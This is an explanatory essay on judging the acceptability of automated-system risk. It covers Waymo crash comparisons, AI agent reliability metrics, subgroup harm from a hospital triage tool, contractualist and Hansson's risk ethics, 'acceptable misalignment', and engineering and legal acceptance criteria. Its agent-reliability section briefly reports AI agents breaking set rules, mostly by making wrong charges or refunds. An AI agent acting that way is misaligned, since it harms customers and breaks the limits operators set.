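Since the two corrections work in opposite directions, their agreement is good evidence that the reduction is real, at least on surface streets in these cities. Mixing them would be misleading, because comparing the Waymo rate from one row with the human rate from the other gives a reduction of either 55% or 93%.

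The human crash rate used for comparison also depends on the area chosen. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it allows for unreported crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes, whereas the IIHS researchers used the average for the whole urban area. Counting crashes of every severity, they found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was only 35% lower than the human rate, although Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police may explain the low figure.

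People also disagree about whether the average driver is a fair standard. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below that average does not make a driverless service "safe". Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low" in its headline. In simulations, Waymo compares its cars with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so a somewhat stricter standard made little difference. Crash data cannot show how much safer than the average driver the public wants these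 cars to be.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by a similar proportion. Having fewer people at risk benefits the city as a whole, but a passenger would want the injury rate for occupied cars. The mileage needed to calculate that rate is not public.

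Teoh and colleagues add that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the city. But at Waymo's published rates, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Crashes are fairly easy to count. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking or editing files, fail in more varied ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore use twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions:

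- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. The tests do not include deliberate attacks.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks set rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

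One of the consistency metrics can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. It is calculated as (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, and then averaged over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. The first always completes the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, so it scores 1. The second has an even chance on every task, so it scores close to 0. A travel agency could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

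The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models judged their overall chances of success more accurately, but on the general tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

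Recent models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score has the same weakness. It is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, with severity measured from 0 to 1. An agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that makes minor errors, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. A customer whose personal data the first agent exposed would be unlikely to consider the two equally safe.

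These tests cover a narrow range of work and use only one software setup for each set of tasks. A language model judged the violations. The results also depend on the answer keys. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 original customer service tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Agents looked less predictable on the full set because an agent that is confident and correct appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

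How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Why a record may not carry over

A reliability record applies to a particular version of a system in particular surroundings. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare. But an update can introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. If engineers ignored what they knew about earlier versions, a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it has fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. Ignoring that knowledge would be too cautious,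 since most of the system stays the same and Waymo tests each release before using it. Still, the case for a new release depends on those tests and on its similarity to earlier releases, as well as on the 271.3 million miles.

Moving the cars to a new place raises similar doubts. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The published comparison excludes freeways. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Waymo had a recall in June 2026 involving cars that could not recognise a closed freeway. The low injury rate on surface streets did not reveal that fault.

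Early results from a new city can also look worse than they are. The Carscoops headline refers to an IIHS finding that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than human drivers', but that finding is based on two crashes. Waymo reports that over 21 million miles there, it has had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

People may also change how they use a system. The pharmacy might build up an excellent record with adults who ask about common painkillers, and then parents might begin asking about doses for babies. The software would be the same, but the record would be little help in judging how well it handles the new questions. Littlewood and Strigini observed that even an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that engineers had no way to predict one site's results from another's.

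Unreported harm is probably a bigger problem for chatbots and public services than for cars. A serious crash leaves wreckage, and US law requires the operator to report it. Even there, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish the necessary mileage. A person who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may never connect the illness with the answer, and someone wrongly refused a benefit may simply give up. If only a share r of failures ever reaches the record, the bound for a clean record becomes:

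p ≈ 3/(r × n)

If a system has no reported failures in 10,000 uses, but only one failure in ten is reported, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day, ten times the upper limit if every failure were reported.

### When a falling average hides harm to one group

Even a complete and up-to-date record can mislead if it contains only totals. Suppose the hospital with 200,000 patients a year replaces its tool for ranking emergency patients. The new version reads nurses' notes better overall, but does worse with the shorter notes nurses write when they speak to a patient through an interpreter.

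| Patients | Number a year | Wrongly delayed, old version | Wrongly delayed, new version | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 180,000 | 18 | 9 | Halved |
| Interpreter | 20,000 | 2 | 6 | Tripled |
| All | 200,000 | 20 | 15 | Down 25% |

The hospital could truthfully report a 25% fall in wrongful delays even though the risk has tripled for patients who need an interpreter. These patients make up a tenth of all patients but now suffer 40% of the delays. The hospital would discover this only if it recorded who had used an interpreter and looked at the groups separately.

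Even with separate figures, a rise from two cases to six in a year could easily be chance, so managers might wait several years for firmer evidence while the harm continued. Small groups are hardest to protect this way because their records contain the fewest cases. The hospital could learn sooner by running both versions on several thousand past cases that involved an interpreter and asking doctors to check the rankings.

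## Deciding whose acceptance counts

If the hospital had separate figures for each group, it would learn that its new ranking tool has cut wrongful delays overall from 20 a year to 15 but tripled them for patients who need an interpreter. To know whether it may keep using the tool, it would also need a full list of the people the tool affects and a defensible reason for putting them at risk.

### Listing the people affected

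Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people concerned by three roles: bearing the risk, benefiting, and deciding. One person can have several roles, and the analyst then looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. For the hospital's tool, a rough list might be:

| Group | Bears risk | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who don't need an interpreter | Half as much as before | Yes | No |
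| Patients who need an interpreter | Three times as much as before | Perhaps, from shorter queues | No |
| Relatives and carers | Lost work, bereavement | When the patient does | No |
| Nurses | Blame for wrong rankings | Less paperwork | Sometimes |
| Hospital managers | Hardly any | Lower costs | Yes |
| The supplier | Some legal risk | Sales | Partly |

Patients who need an interpreter bear the most risk but have no say in the decision, while the managers who make it benefit and bear hardly any risk. The tool therefore needs a better justification than a falling average, though it may still be acceptable.

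An evaluator can fill in such a list by tracing the effects of the system's output until they run out. When the software moves one patient up the queue, another waits longer, and a relative of the one waiting may have to stay home to look after him. A driverless taxi affects its passengers, cyclists, the driver behind it and the cab driver who loses fares. Some affected people cannot speak for themselves, such as babies, unconscious patients and people who will fall ill ten years from now. Someone has to speak for them, and the evaluator should record who chose that person, because a supplier could pick somebody likely to accept the system.

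Evaluators often miss groups for ordinary reasons, such as holding a consultation online, in English and during working hours. Taebi points out that some people have fewer opportunities to take part than others, and that studies of acceptance rarely consider future generations or people in other countries.

Evaluators can also miss people because the harm to them is invisible. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals that each give cancer to five extra people in every 1,000 exposed. One causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify every victim. Another raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, so statisticians can detect the increase, but nobody can tell which patients the chemical made ill. The last raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which looks no different from chance. The suffering is much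 the same in each case. Software that slightly raised the refusal rate for benefit claimants who are often refused anyway would resemble the lung cancer case. Evaluators therefore need to ask how a system could harm each group, and not just wait for victims to come forward.

### Total benefit and majority approval

Assume for now that the hospital can run only one version of its tool. The simplest defence of the new version is that it does more good than harm overall. That defence rests on three premises:

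- Harms and benefits to different people can go on a single scale.
- It makes no difference whose harms and benefits they are.
- A risk is acceptable if the expected benefits, meaning each benefit multiplied by its probability, outweigh the expected harms.

On these premises the new version is preferable, since 15 delays are better than 20. Hansson grants that this reasoning has force when a decision covers many cases. For example, if compulsory seat belts would cut expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year.

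Hansson objects to the second premise. In one of his examples, a factory manager can stop a gas leak by sending in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or can release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair to him. Many people will disagree, since refusing leads to about nine more deaths on average. His example of a polluting factory is more persuasive and closer to the hospital's situation. All of Sweden shares the profits, but the neighbours bear the entire health risk and get only a small part of the gain.

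A defence based on majority approval assumes instead that every affected person has an equal say and that the minority must accept the result. The new version would probably win a vote too, because 90% of patients gain from it. But each person's vote counts equally, however much they have at stake. The new version lowers the risk for most patients by 0.5 in 10,000 and raises it for those who need an interpreter by 2 in 10,000, which is four times as much. A majority could approve almost any arrangement that put the remaining risk on a small enough group.

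### Consent

Those who rely on consent assume that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that only the person exposed can waive it. A patient who needs an interpreter could then veto the new version, and any other patient could veto the old one, which is twice as risky for them. Hansson describes the result as a society of stalemates, in which you can forbid me to drive through your town and I can forbid you to heat your house with coal. Taebi adds that informed consent works well in medicine because usually only one patient's interests are at stake, whereas a technology affects many people with conflicting interests.

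Philosophers sometimes turn to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would agree on anything.

### Reasonable rejection

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon looks for objections instead of agreement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes him, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The theory, called contractualism, works roughly as follows:

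1. Take a principle that would permit the risk, and set it beside the alternatives.
2. Work out the burden that each would place on a person in each position. These are reasons that anyone in that position would normally have, so an unconscious patient counts as much as a talkative one.
3. Compare the objections one person at a time, without adding them up.
4. Dismiss an objection if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

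*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates the third step with a case in which we could kill one person, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong however many people it would help, because no single person's discomfort weighs as much as his death.

If the hospital compares changes in individual risk, it will choose the old version. A patient who needs an interpreter faces an extra risk of 2 in 10,000 under the new version, while any other patient faces an extra risk of at most 0.5 in 10,000 under the old one, so the patient who needs an interpreter has the stronger objection. Choosing the old version protects the minority, but five more patients a year suffer a wrongful delay. Derek Parfit gives a starker case, in which doctors can let one person live to 70 instead of 30, or let that person and a million others each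 live to 35 instead of 30. Comparing people one at a time favours the single person, which Parfit considers clearly wrong. Some contractualists accept this result, while others give up the ban on adding together different people's objections.

People can object to disrespect as well as to a loss of welfare. Suppose a park has to keep most people off its grass and lets only a privileged racial minority walk on it. The people kept off could reject that rule as disrespectful, even if they would accept a rule that kept everyone off. If most of the hospital's interpreter users belong to ethnic minorities, and managers know the figures and do nothing, those patients could object on similar grounds.

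Choice also matters to Scanlon, though less than it does to a consent theorist. In one of his examples, a city has to remove hazardous waste. Officials put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors, but a curious resident climbs over the barriers and damages her lungs. Scanlon holds her responsible because the city gave her a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm. By the same reasoning, a clear warning might shift some responsibility to an adult who uses the pharmacy's chatbot, but it would shift none to that adult's baby or to a patient on a stretcher who has no say in how the hospital ranks her.

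### Hansson's criterion

Hansson also begins with a right not to be put at risk by others, but he holds that other considerations can override it, and asks which ones. He reaches his answer by revising a series of rules.

Weighing total benefits against total risks fails for the reasons he gave about the polluting factory. Requiring the benefit to the exposed person herself to outweigh her risk would stop nearly all traffic, since she gains nothing from a stranger's drive across town. So he allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do when they accept the risk from each other's driving. The risks exchanged can also be of different kinds. Someone might live near a factory whose products she never buys, but buy the products of another factory whose neighbours put up with its fumes. A risk would then be permissible if it belonged to a social system of risk-taking that worked to the exposed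 person's advantage.

That rule would still permit a society where one class did all the dangerous work and lived only marginally better than it would outside society, because the system would work to everyone's advantage. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement: exposing a person to a risk is permissible only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

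The hospital can apply the two parts of this criterion separately. If nurses working without any tool would wrongly delay 2 patients in 10,000, the new version fails on advantage, because patients who need an interpreter now face a risk of 3 in 10,000. If nurses alone would wrongly delay 4 in 10,000, everyone gains, but the risk falls by only a quarter for patients who need an interpreter and by seven-eighths for everyone else. The hospital then has to defend that division as fair.

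Hansson calls his criterion preliminary and does not define "equitable". The result also depends heavily on which risks and benefits count as part of the system. Managers could argue that patients who need an interpreter also benefit from the new scanner and the free car park, and so have no complaint. The criterion's main practical value is that it requires managers to give reasons for exposing this particular patient to the risk, not just show that the risk is worthwhile overall.

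### Whether reasonable rejection forbids too much

Any widely used system will eventually harm someone badly. If that person's objection always prevailed, contractualists would have to forbid nearly everything. They can partly reply that they compare a system with its alternatives, and that triage without software also harms people. But this reply is incomplete when the alternative is merely inconvenient.

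In Endörfer's air travel example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance over a lifetime of serious injury from a falling aircraft part, so about ten of them will be hurt. One is Jeb, an Amish farmer, who loses an arm. Contractualists disagree about when to assess his objection.

Ex ante contractualists assess Jeb's burden before anyone knows the outcome, and discount the injury by its improbability. A one in a million chance of losing an arm is a small burden compared with giving up air travel, so they permit flying. Ex post contractualists assess the burden from the position people will be in afterwards. Somebody will almost certainly lose an arm, which is worse than anything a passenger would suffer from a ban, so they have to forbid flying unless something else lightens Jeb's burden.

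The ex ante view is more convenient, but it has two awkward consequences, one of which Endörfer calls callousness. Paying everyone under the flight paths $0.50 in advance has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to each person who is injured. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to insist on the larger payment, and could tell Jeb that he is owed nothing beyond his 50 cents.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, develops an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus threatens to kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would completely cure 999,000 but fail in the other 1,000 because of their genes. If doctors know who those 1,000 are, Frick's ex ante view favours the first vaccine. If a computer failure has wiped the names, each child given the second vaccine has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying,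 and the same view allows it, even though 1,000 children would die from its use in either case.

The hospital could exploit this loophole by never recording who used an interpreter. Every patient's risk would then appear to fall from 1 in 10,000 to 0.75 in 10,000, and nobody would have an objection to the new version. Frick's view limits this excuse, because it relies on justifiable limits to what anyone must spend on finding out more, and a box on the admission form costs almost nothing. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a more thorough fix, in which objections are weaker only when the objective risk is lower, not when people merely lack information. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of this kind exist at the physical level.

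Endörfer prefers to defend the ex post view by showing that it forbids less than critics think. Full compensation would remove Jeb's objection, so airlines may fly if they pay for the harm. However, nobody may shoot at people's legs and then pay them, and compensation cannot make up for a death. When the harms on both sides are comparable, ex post contractualists can choose the option that harms fewer people, so they can let ambulances speed if this kills one person and saves two. Endörfer accepts that his view remains demanding in other cases, and suggests that airlines should perhaps not fly over homes if they cannot prevent deaths.

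He also limits the ex post view to harms that are almost certain to happen to someone, but his numerical test for this is too loose. He counts a harm as foreseeable if each of n people has a 1 in n chance of suffering it. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person is harmed is only about 63%. Jeb's case still easily qualifies, because ten injuries are expected.

The two views favour different versions of the hospital's system. On the ex ante view, patients who need an interpreter have the strongest objection, so the hospital should choose the old version. On the ex post view, some patients suffer a dangerous delay under either version, and their burdens are comparable. An ex post contractualist who lets numbers break ties would choose the new version, which has 15 delays rather than 20, unless it also wronged the minority by discriminating against them. The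 claim that nobody could reasonably reject a system is therefore incomplete until its author says whether it is meant ex ante or ex post. A cautious hospital could compare each group's risk before deployment, collect the information it can get easily, and promise full compensation to anyone harmed. This would address the most serious complaint against the ex ante view, though it would not reconcile the two theories.

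### Who decides what is reasonable

Contractualists consider the reasons people in a given position would have, which may differ from the reasons they actually give. An engineer could therefore decide alone that a patient's objection was unreasonable, and describe the system as acceptable to everyone.

Taebi uses "reasonable" in the philosopher John Rawls's sense, in which reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms and to keep to them if others do. People can meet that standard without understanding the software. Distrust of experts can also be reasonable. Hansson points out that experts have been wrong before, and that for everyone else the chance that they are wrong again may be the largest part of the risk. Taebi adds that the emotional reactions of people at risk can reveal ethical problems that analysts have overlooked.

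Taebi proposes using ethical analysis and the opinions of affected people to correct each other, through a method from Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium. The method has three levels: considered judgements about particular cases, general principles, and moral theories. Participants move between the levels and revise whatever does not fit. At the hospital, patients might judge it wrong to triple one group's risk, and propose the principle that no group's risk may rise. A nurse might reply that almost every update makes something slightly worse for somebody. They could then settle on a principle that forbids only substantial increases, and ask whether any theory of fairness supports it.

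Taebi also suggests that in a dispute over nuclear waste, everyone should answer as if the waste were coming to their own community. Similarly, the hospital's managers could answer as if they needed an interpreter. He admits that participants may never agree and that the method still needs testing in practice, but even a failed attempt can show why people disagree. The correction also has to cover acceptance, because people sometimes accept a risk for bad reasons. For example, a payment to a community can be a bribe rather than fair compensation.

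*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines acceptability by reasonable objection and calls for affected people to help apply the definition. Somebody still has to rule on each objection, and contractualism does not determine who. This creates a real risk that experts will overrule the public. Evaluators can reduce that risk by recording each objection in the person's own words, publishing the comparison behind any rejection, and letting someone independent of the developer hear appeals.

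### Acceptable misalignment

AI researchers use "alignment" for the effort to make a system's behaviour fit human values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) rejects the common assumption that behaviour is more acceptable the better it fits those values. The paper is about robots that keep learning after their designers have finished work on them.

They begin by arguing that complete alignment is impossible. Nobody has undisputed authority to choose the values. A short list of values leaves too much to interpretation, and a long one contains conflicts. Values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their exceptions. Some misalignment will therefore remain, and even a closely aligned robot may learn something people find unacceptable. Developers should ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable, as the designer of a playground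 does, knowing that some children will fall. van Lier and colleagues set three conditions:

- The residual risk is limited. This depends on likelihood and severity, but also on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms could accumulate.
- The risk is justified. Developers have to consider who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress.
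- The judgement is open to revision. A playground that was once safe may burn children's skin as summers get hotter.

One proposal is to introduce robots in stages, beginning with tests of the robot itself and of its fit with a particular setting. The robot would then work in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, and only later in private homes. At each stage, people could stop or change the experiment.

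Disputes over authority and changing values make perfect alignment very unlikely, but they do not prove it impossible in theory. Van Lier and colleagues need only the weaker claim that some misalignment will remain, which is hard to deny.

Their central claim, that more alignment does not by itself make behaviour acceptable, is sound if alignment means average agreement. The hospital's new tool agrees with doctors' judgements more often than the old one, yet it gives one group a strong new reason to object. The claim is less convincing if "human values" already include fairness between groups, because a tool that tripled one group's risk might then not count as better aligned. But developers usually measure alignment with aggregate scores, so the warning is useful.

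The conditions also have gaps. Van Lier and colleagues sometimes describe acceptable misalignment as having minimal consequences for society, but that description would also fit a delay that kills one patient. They require justification but offer no test for it, which Hansson's criterion or Scanlon's could supply. They leave the decision about a particular setting to a group of experts, which may include "other stakeholders" but need not include the people who bear the risk. Revision comes too late for anyone who has suffered irreversible harm. Van Lier and colleagues leave for later work whether the approach suits systems based on language models, such as the pharmacy's chatbot.

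Even so, the requirement to limit risk as far as reasonably possible would help the hospital by prompting managers to look beyond the two versions they started with. If the supplier let the hospital run both, nurses could use the old version for patients who need an interpreter and the new one for everyone else. Expected delays would fall to 11 a year, and nobody's risk would rise. Patients who need an interpreter would still face twice the risk of other patients, so the hospital would owe them an explanation and a date for reviewing the gap.

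## Setting the level of acceptable risk

The hospital now knows what each version of its ranking tool would do to each group of patients. It still needs an acceptance criterion, and it should choose one before testing so that it cannot simply pick one the tool meets. Safety engineers and regulators use several criteria, and the same tool can meet one and fail another.

### As low as reasonably practicable

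British law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 court ruling, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, they must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ALARP therefore favours safety more than an ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which would reject any precaution whose cost exceeded its benefit.

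The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds limits on a person's risk of death per year:

- A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits.
- A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The regulator would not usually ask for more, although the legal duty still applies.
- People may run a risk between these limits for the sake of its benefits, but only if it is ALARP.

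Suppose one wrongful delay in ten at the hospital is fatal, and each patient visits once a year. Under the new version, a patient who needs an interpreter has a 3 in 100,000 chance of dying from a delay. That falls between the limits, so the hospital has to look for affordable ways to reduce it. Running both versions of the tool, each for the patients it serves better, would prevent four delays a year, or 0.4 deaths on average. If the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000 a year. If running both cost £100,000, the hospital would clearly have to do it. If it cost £1.2 million, the hospital would not do it on a simple cost–benefit analysis, but ALARP might still require it. The HSE has not fixed how large a disproportion counts as "gross".

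ALARP becomes stricter as technology improves, because a precaution that was once too expensive may become affordable. It also needs an upper limit on risk, because doing everything practicable may not make a system safe enough. If the best available software misreads one stop sign in 200, the car would be unfit for the road even if its developers had done all they reasonably could.

The HSE's limits are hard to apply to mass-market software. If each of the pharmacy app's two million customers faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, about 200 would die annually. Few people would tolerate that from a chatbot, even if no individual's risk exceeded the limit. The limits also cover only deaths, so they don't help decide how often software may wrongly refuse a benefit.

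### Comparison with the present system

A new system can also be judged against the one it replaces. One version of this rule, known by the French phrase *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires the new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Positive risk balance, a stricter rule popular with makers of driverless cars, requires the cars to cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. The argument for both rules is that people already live with the present risk, and that rejecting a safer system would lead to more deaths.

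European and United Nations rules also use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). The EU regulation ties the comparison to the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, but the UN regulation does not. The difference matters because human crash rates vary widely from place to place.

The comparison can also leave out part of what the new system replaces. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that robotaxis may draw passengers away from public transport, which is far safer than driving. Total deaths could then rise even if robotaxis were as safe as human drivers. They also note that a German government ethics commission proposed positive risk balance together with other restrictions, such as a ban on choosing crash victims by personal characteristics,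 but that the industry usually focuses on the risk balance.

People who live with the present system do not necessarily accept it. If a benefits office wrongly refuses one claim in ten, software that wrongly refuses one in eleven is an improvement, but claimants may never have agreed to either rate.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Car makers' main safety standard, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition allows for considerations of fairness as well as numbers, but it doesn't specify whose moral concepts are valid or how an engineer can find out.

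In practice, Koopman and Widen report, companies assess hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. Suppose a car has 20 hazards, each causing one death per billion miles. Each hazard's death rate is less than a tenth of the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, but together the hazards cause two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly double the human rate.

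Another standard, UL 4600, strongly recommends adding up the risks, but it defines "acceptable" as whatever is sufficient to achieve the overall risk set in the safety case, which gives whoever writes the case a lot of latitude. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes two sets of criteria, one for the vehicle's driving as a whole and one for particular scenarios. Developers would define both in line with stakeholders' expectations and keep checking them after deployment. Using both sets would catch a car that has a good overall record but handles one situation badly, such as a child stepping out from behind a bus.

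Waymo also writes acceptance criteria for its hazards. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) explains that the company has to justify these criteria and treats them as predictions until the cars are in service.

### Limits that no average can offset

Koopman and Widen would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One would usually be a limit on total risk, but a low total could not make up for breaking another constraint. They imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. For example, pedestrian deaths might rise from 20 to 40 a year while other road deaths fell from 80 to 10. The cars would easily pass a test of positive risk balance but fail a constraint that pedestrian deaths must not rise.

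Constraints can also cover behaviour that rarely appears in crash statistics. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, and in many of them the cars got in the way of emergency crews. Nobody could definitively show that this had injured anyone, but it delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies. Eleven of the incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen suggest a rule that a robotaxi must leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates.

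McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, extend this approach to any complex system. They write constraints as guarantees, each with the assumptions it depends on. For example, the guarantee that a self-navigating ferry will keep a minimum distance from obstacles depends on the assumption that its sensors report every obstacle. They then ask how a guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions held, and how an assumption could be false. They accept that nobody can be certain a guarantee will hold. Someone setting a constraint therefore still has to decide what probability of a breach is acceptable.

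Constraints can also lead to deaths. Koopman and Widen discuss a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour until a recall. They expect that people would still see an unreasonable risk in automating a breach of traffic law, even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented more rear-end collisions than they caused other crashes. Some people would disagree and prefer fewer injuries. Stakeholders may also demand conflicting constraints, and Koopman and Widen's definitions do not settle which should take priority. Fixed constraints are easiest to defend when they are few and protect people from serious harm they cannot avoid.

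The hospital's options show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule | New version for everyone | Each version where it does better |
|---|---|---|
| HSE limit for the public | Passes: highest risk of death is 3 in 100,000 | Passes: 1 in 100,000 |
| ALARP | Fails if running both is affordable | Passes if no other affordable step remains |
| Positive risk balance | Passes: 15 delays instead of 20 | Passes: 11 delays |
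| No group's risk may rise | Fails: one group's risk triples | Passes |

The table leaves out the "absence of unreasonable risk" rule because these figures alone cannot show whether the risk is unreasonable. The hospital could sensibly combine the other rules: an upper limit on each patient's risk, an overall improvement, a ban on substantial increases in risk for any group, and a duty to keep looking for affordable ways to reduce risk.

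### An AI reviewer for government tenders

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, apply a comparison with the present system to government purchasing. Two people normally score each supplier's bid and settle any differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, a language model, GPT-4o, replaced one of the two. Since there is no definitive correct score for a tender, the researchers compared the two processes by how inconsistent their reviewers were on 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the AI:

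R(AI + human) − R(human + human) = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points

They had also set a limit of 5% in advance. They claim in their safety case that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, and conclude that the government can safely adopt it.

The limit is ambiguous because Lee and colleagues define it as a limit on the difference between the two processes, but then compare it with the 2.8% rate itself. If it applies to the difference, the AI process would pass with an inconsistency of 8%, more than two and a half times the present rate. If it applies to the rate itself, the inconsistency could reach 5%, two-thirds above the present rate. Either limit is too loose to support a claim that the new process is "at least as" reliable.

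The unit being counted also matters. If the percentages were simple shares of the 200 tenders, each would represent about six tenders, and they would differ by less than half a tender. The 95% confidence interval for the AI process would run from about 1.3% to 6.1%, so the trial could not rule out a rate above 5%. The interval for the difference, treating the two samples as independent, would run from about −3.5 to +3.1 percentage points, which is within the limit. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the AI process's true rate, which they measured at 2.8%, is below 5%. That is possible if they compared several scores for each tender, which they probably did, because 2.8% of 200 is not a whole number.

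A small building firm that loses a contract by one point can take some reassurance from the trial, because the two scores for a bid seem to differ about as often with an AI reviewer as they did before. But the firm mainly wants to know whether its own score was right, and consistency is weak evidence of that. Two reviewers who both mark down small firms for plain writing would agree with each other. The researchers also measured fairness, but they based their conclusion on the figures for inconsistency.

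The AI could also change the kind of mistakes the firm faces. Human reviewers have different prejudices, so a firm that one reviewer marks harshly may do better with the next. If the same model reviews every tender, it may penalise the same firm every time. The system also gives the remaining human reviewer its assessments and reasons. If she reads them before scoring, she may just agree, which would make the scores more consistent but deprive the firm of an independent second opinion.

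Finally, the firm could ask why 5% is acceptable. Lee and colleagues did not argue for the standard itself, on the grounds that purchasing policy already accepted the process with two human reviewers. That is a reason to compare the AI with that process, but it does not justify the 5% margin. The agency would have a better answer if it knew how often the AI changed which bidder won, had separate results for small firms, and let losing bidders ask for two people to rescore their bids.

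### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act does not specify which of these rules to use, and its Article 9 does not set a level of acceptable residual risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal was more specific and would have made developers reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, considered this unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had interpreted the same words as leaving no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost–benefit analysis in a separate document.

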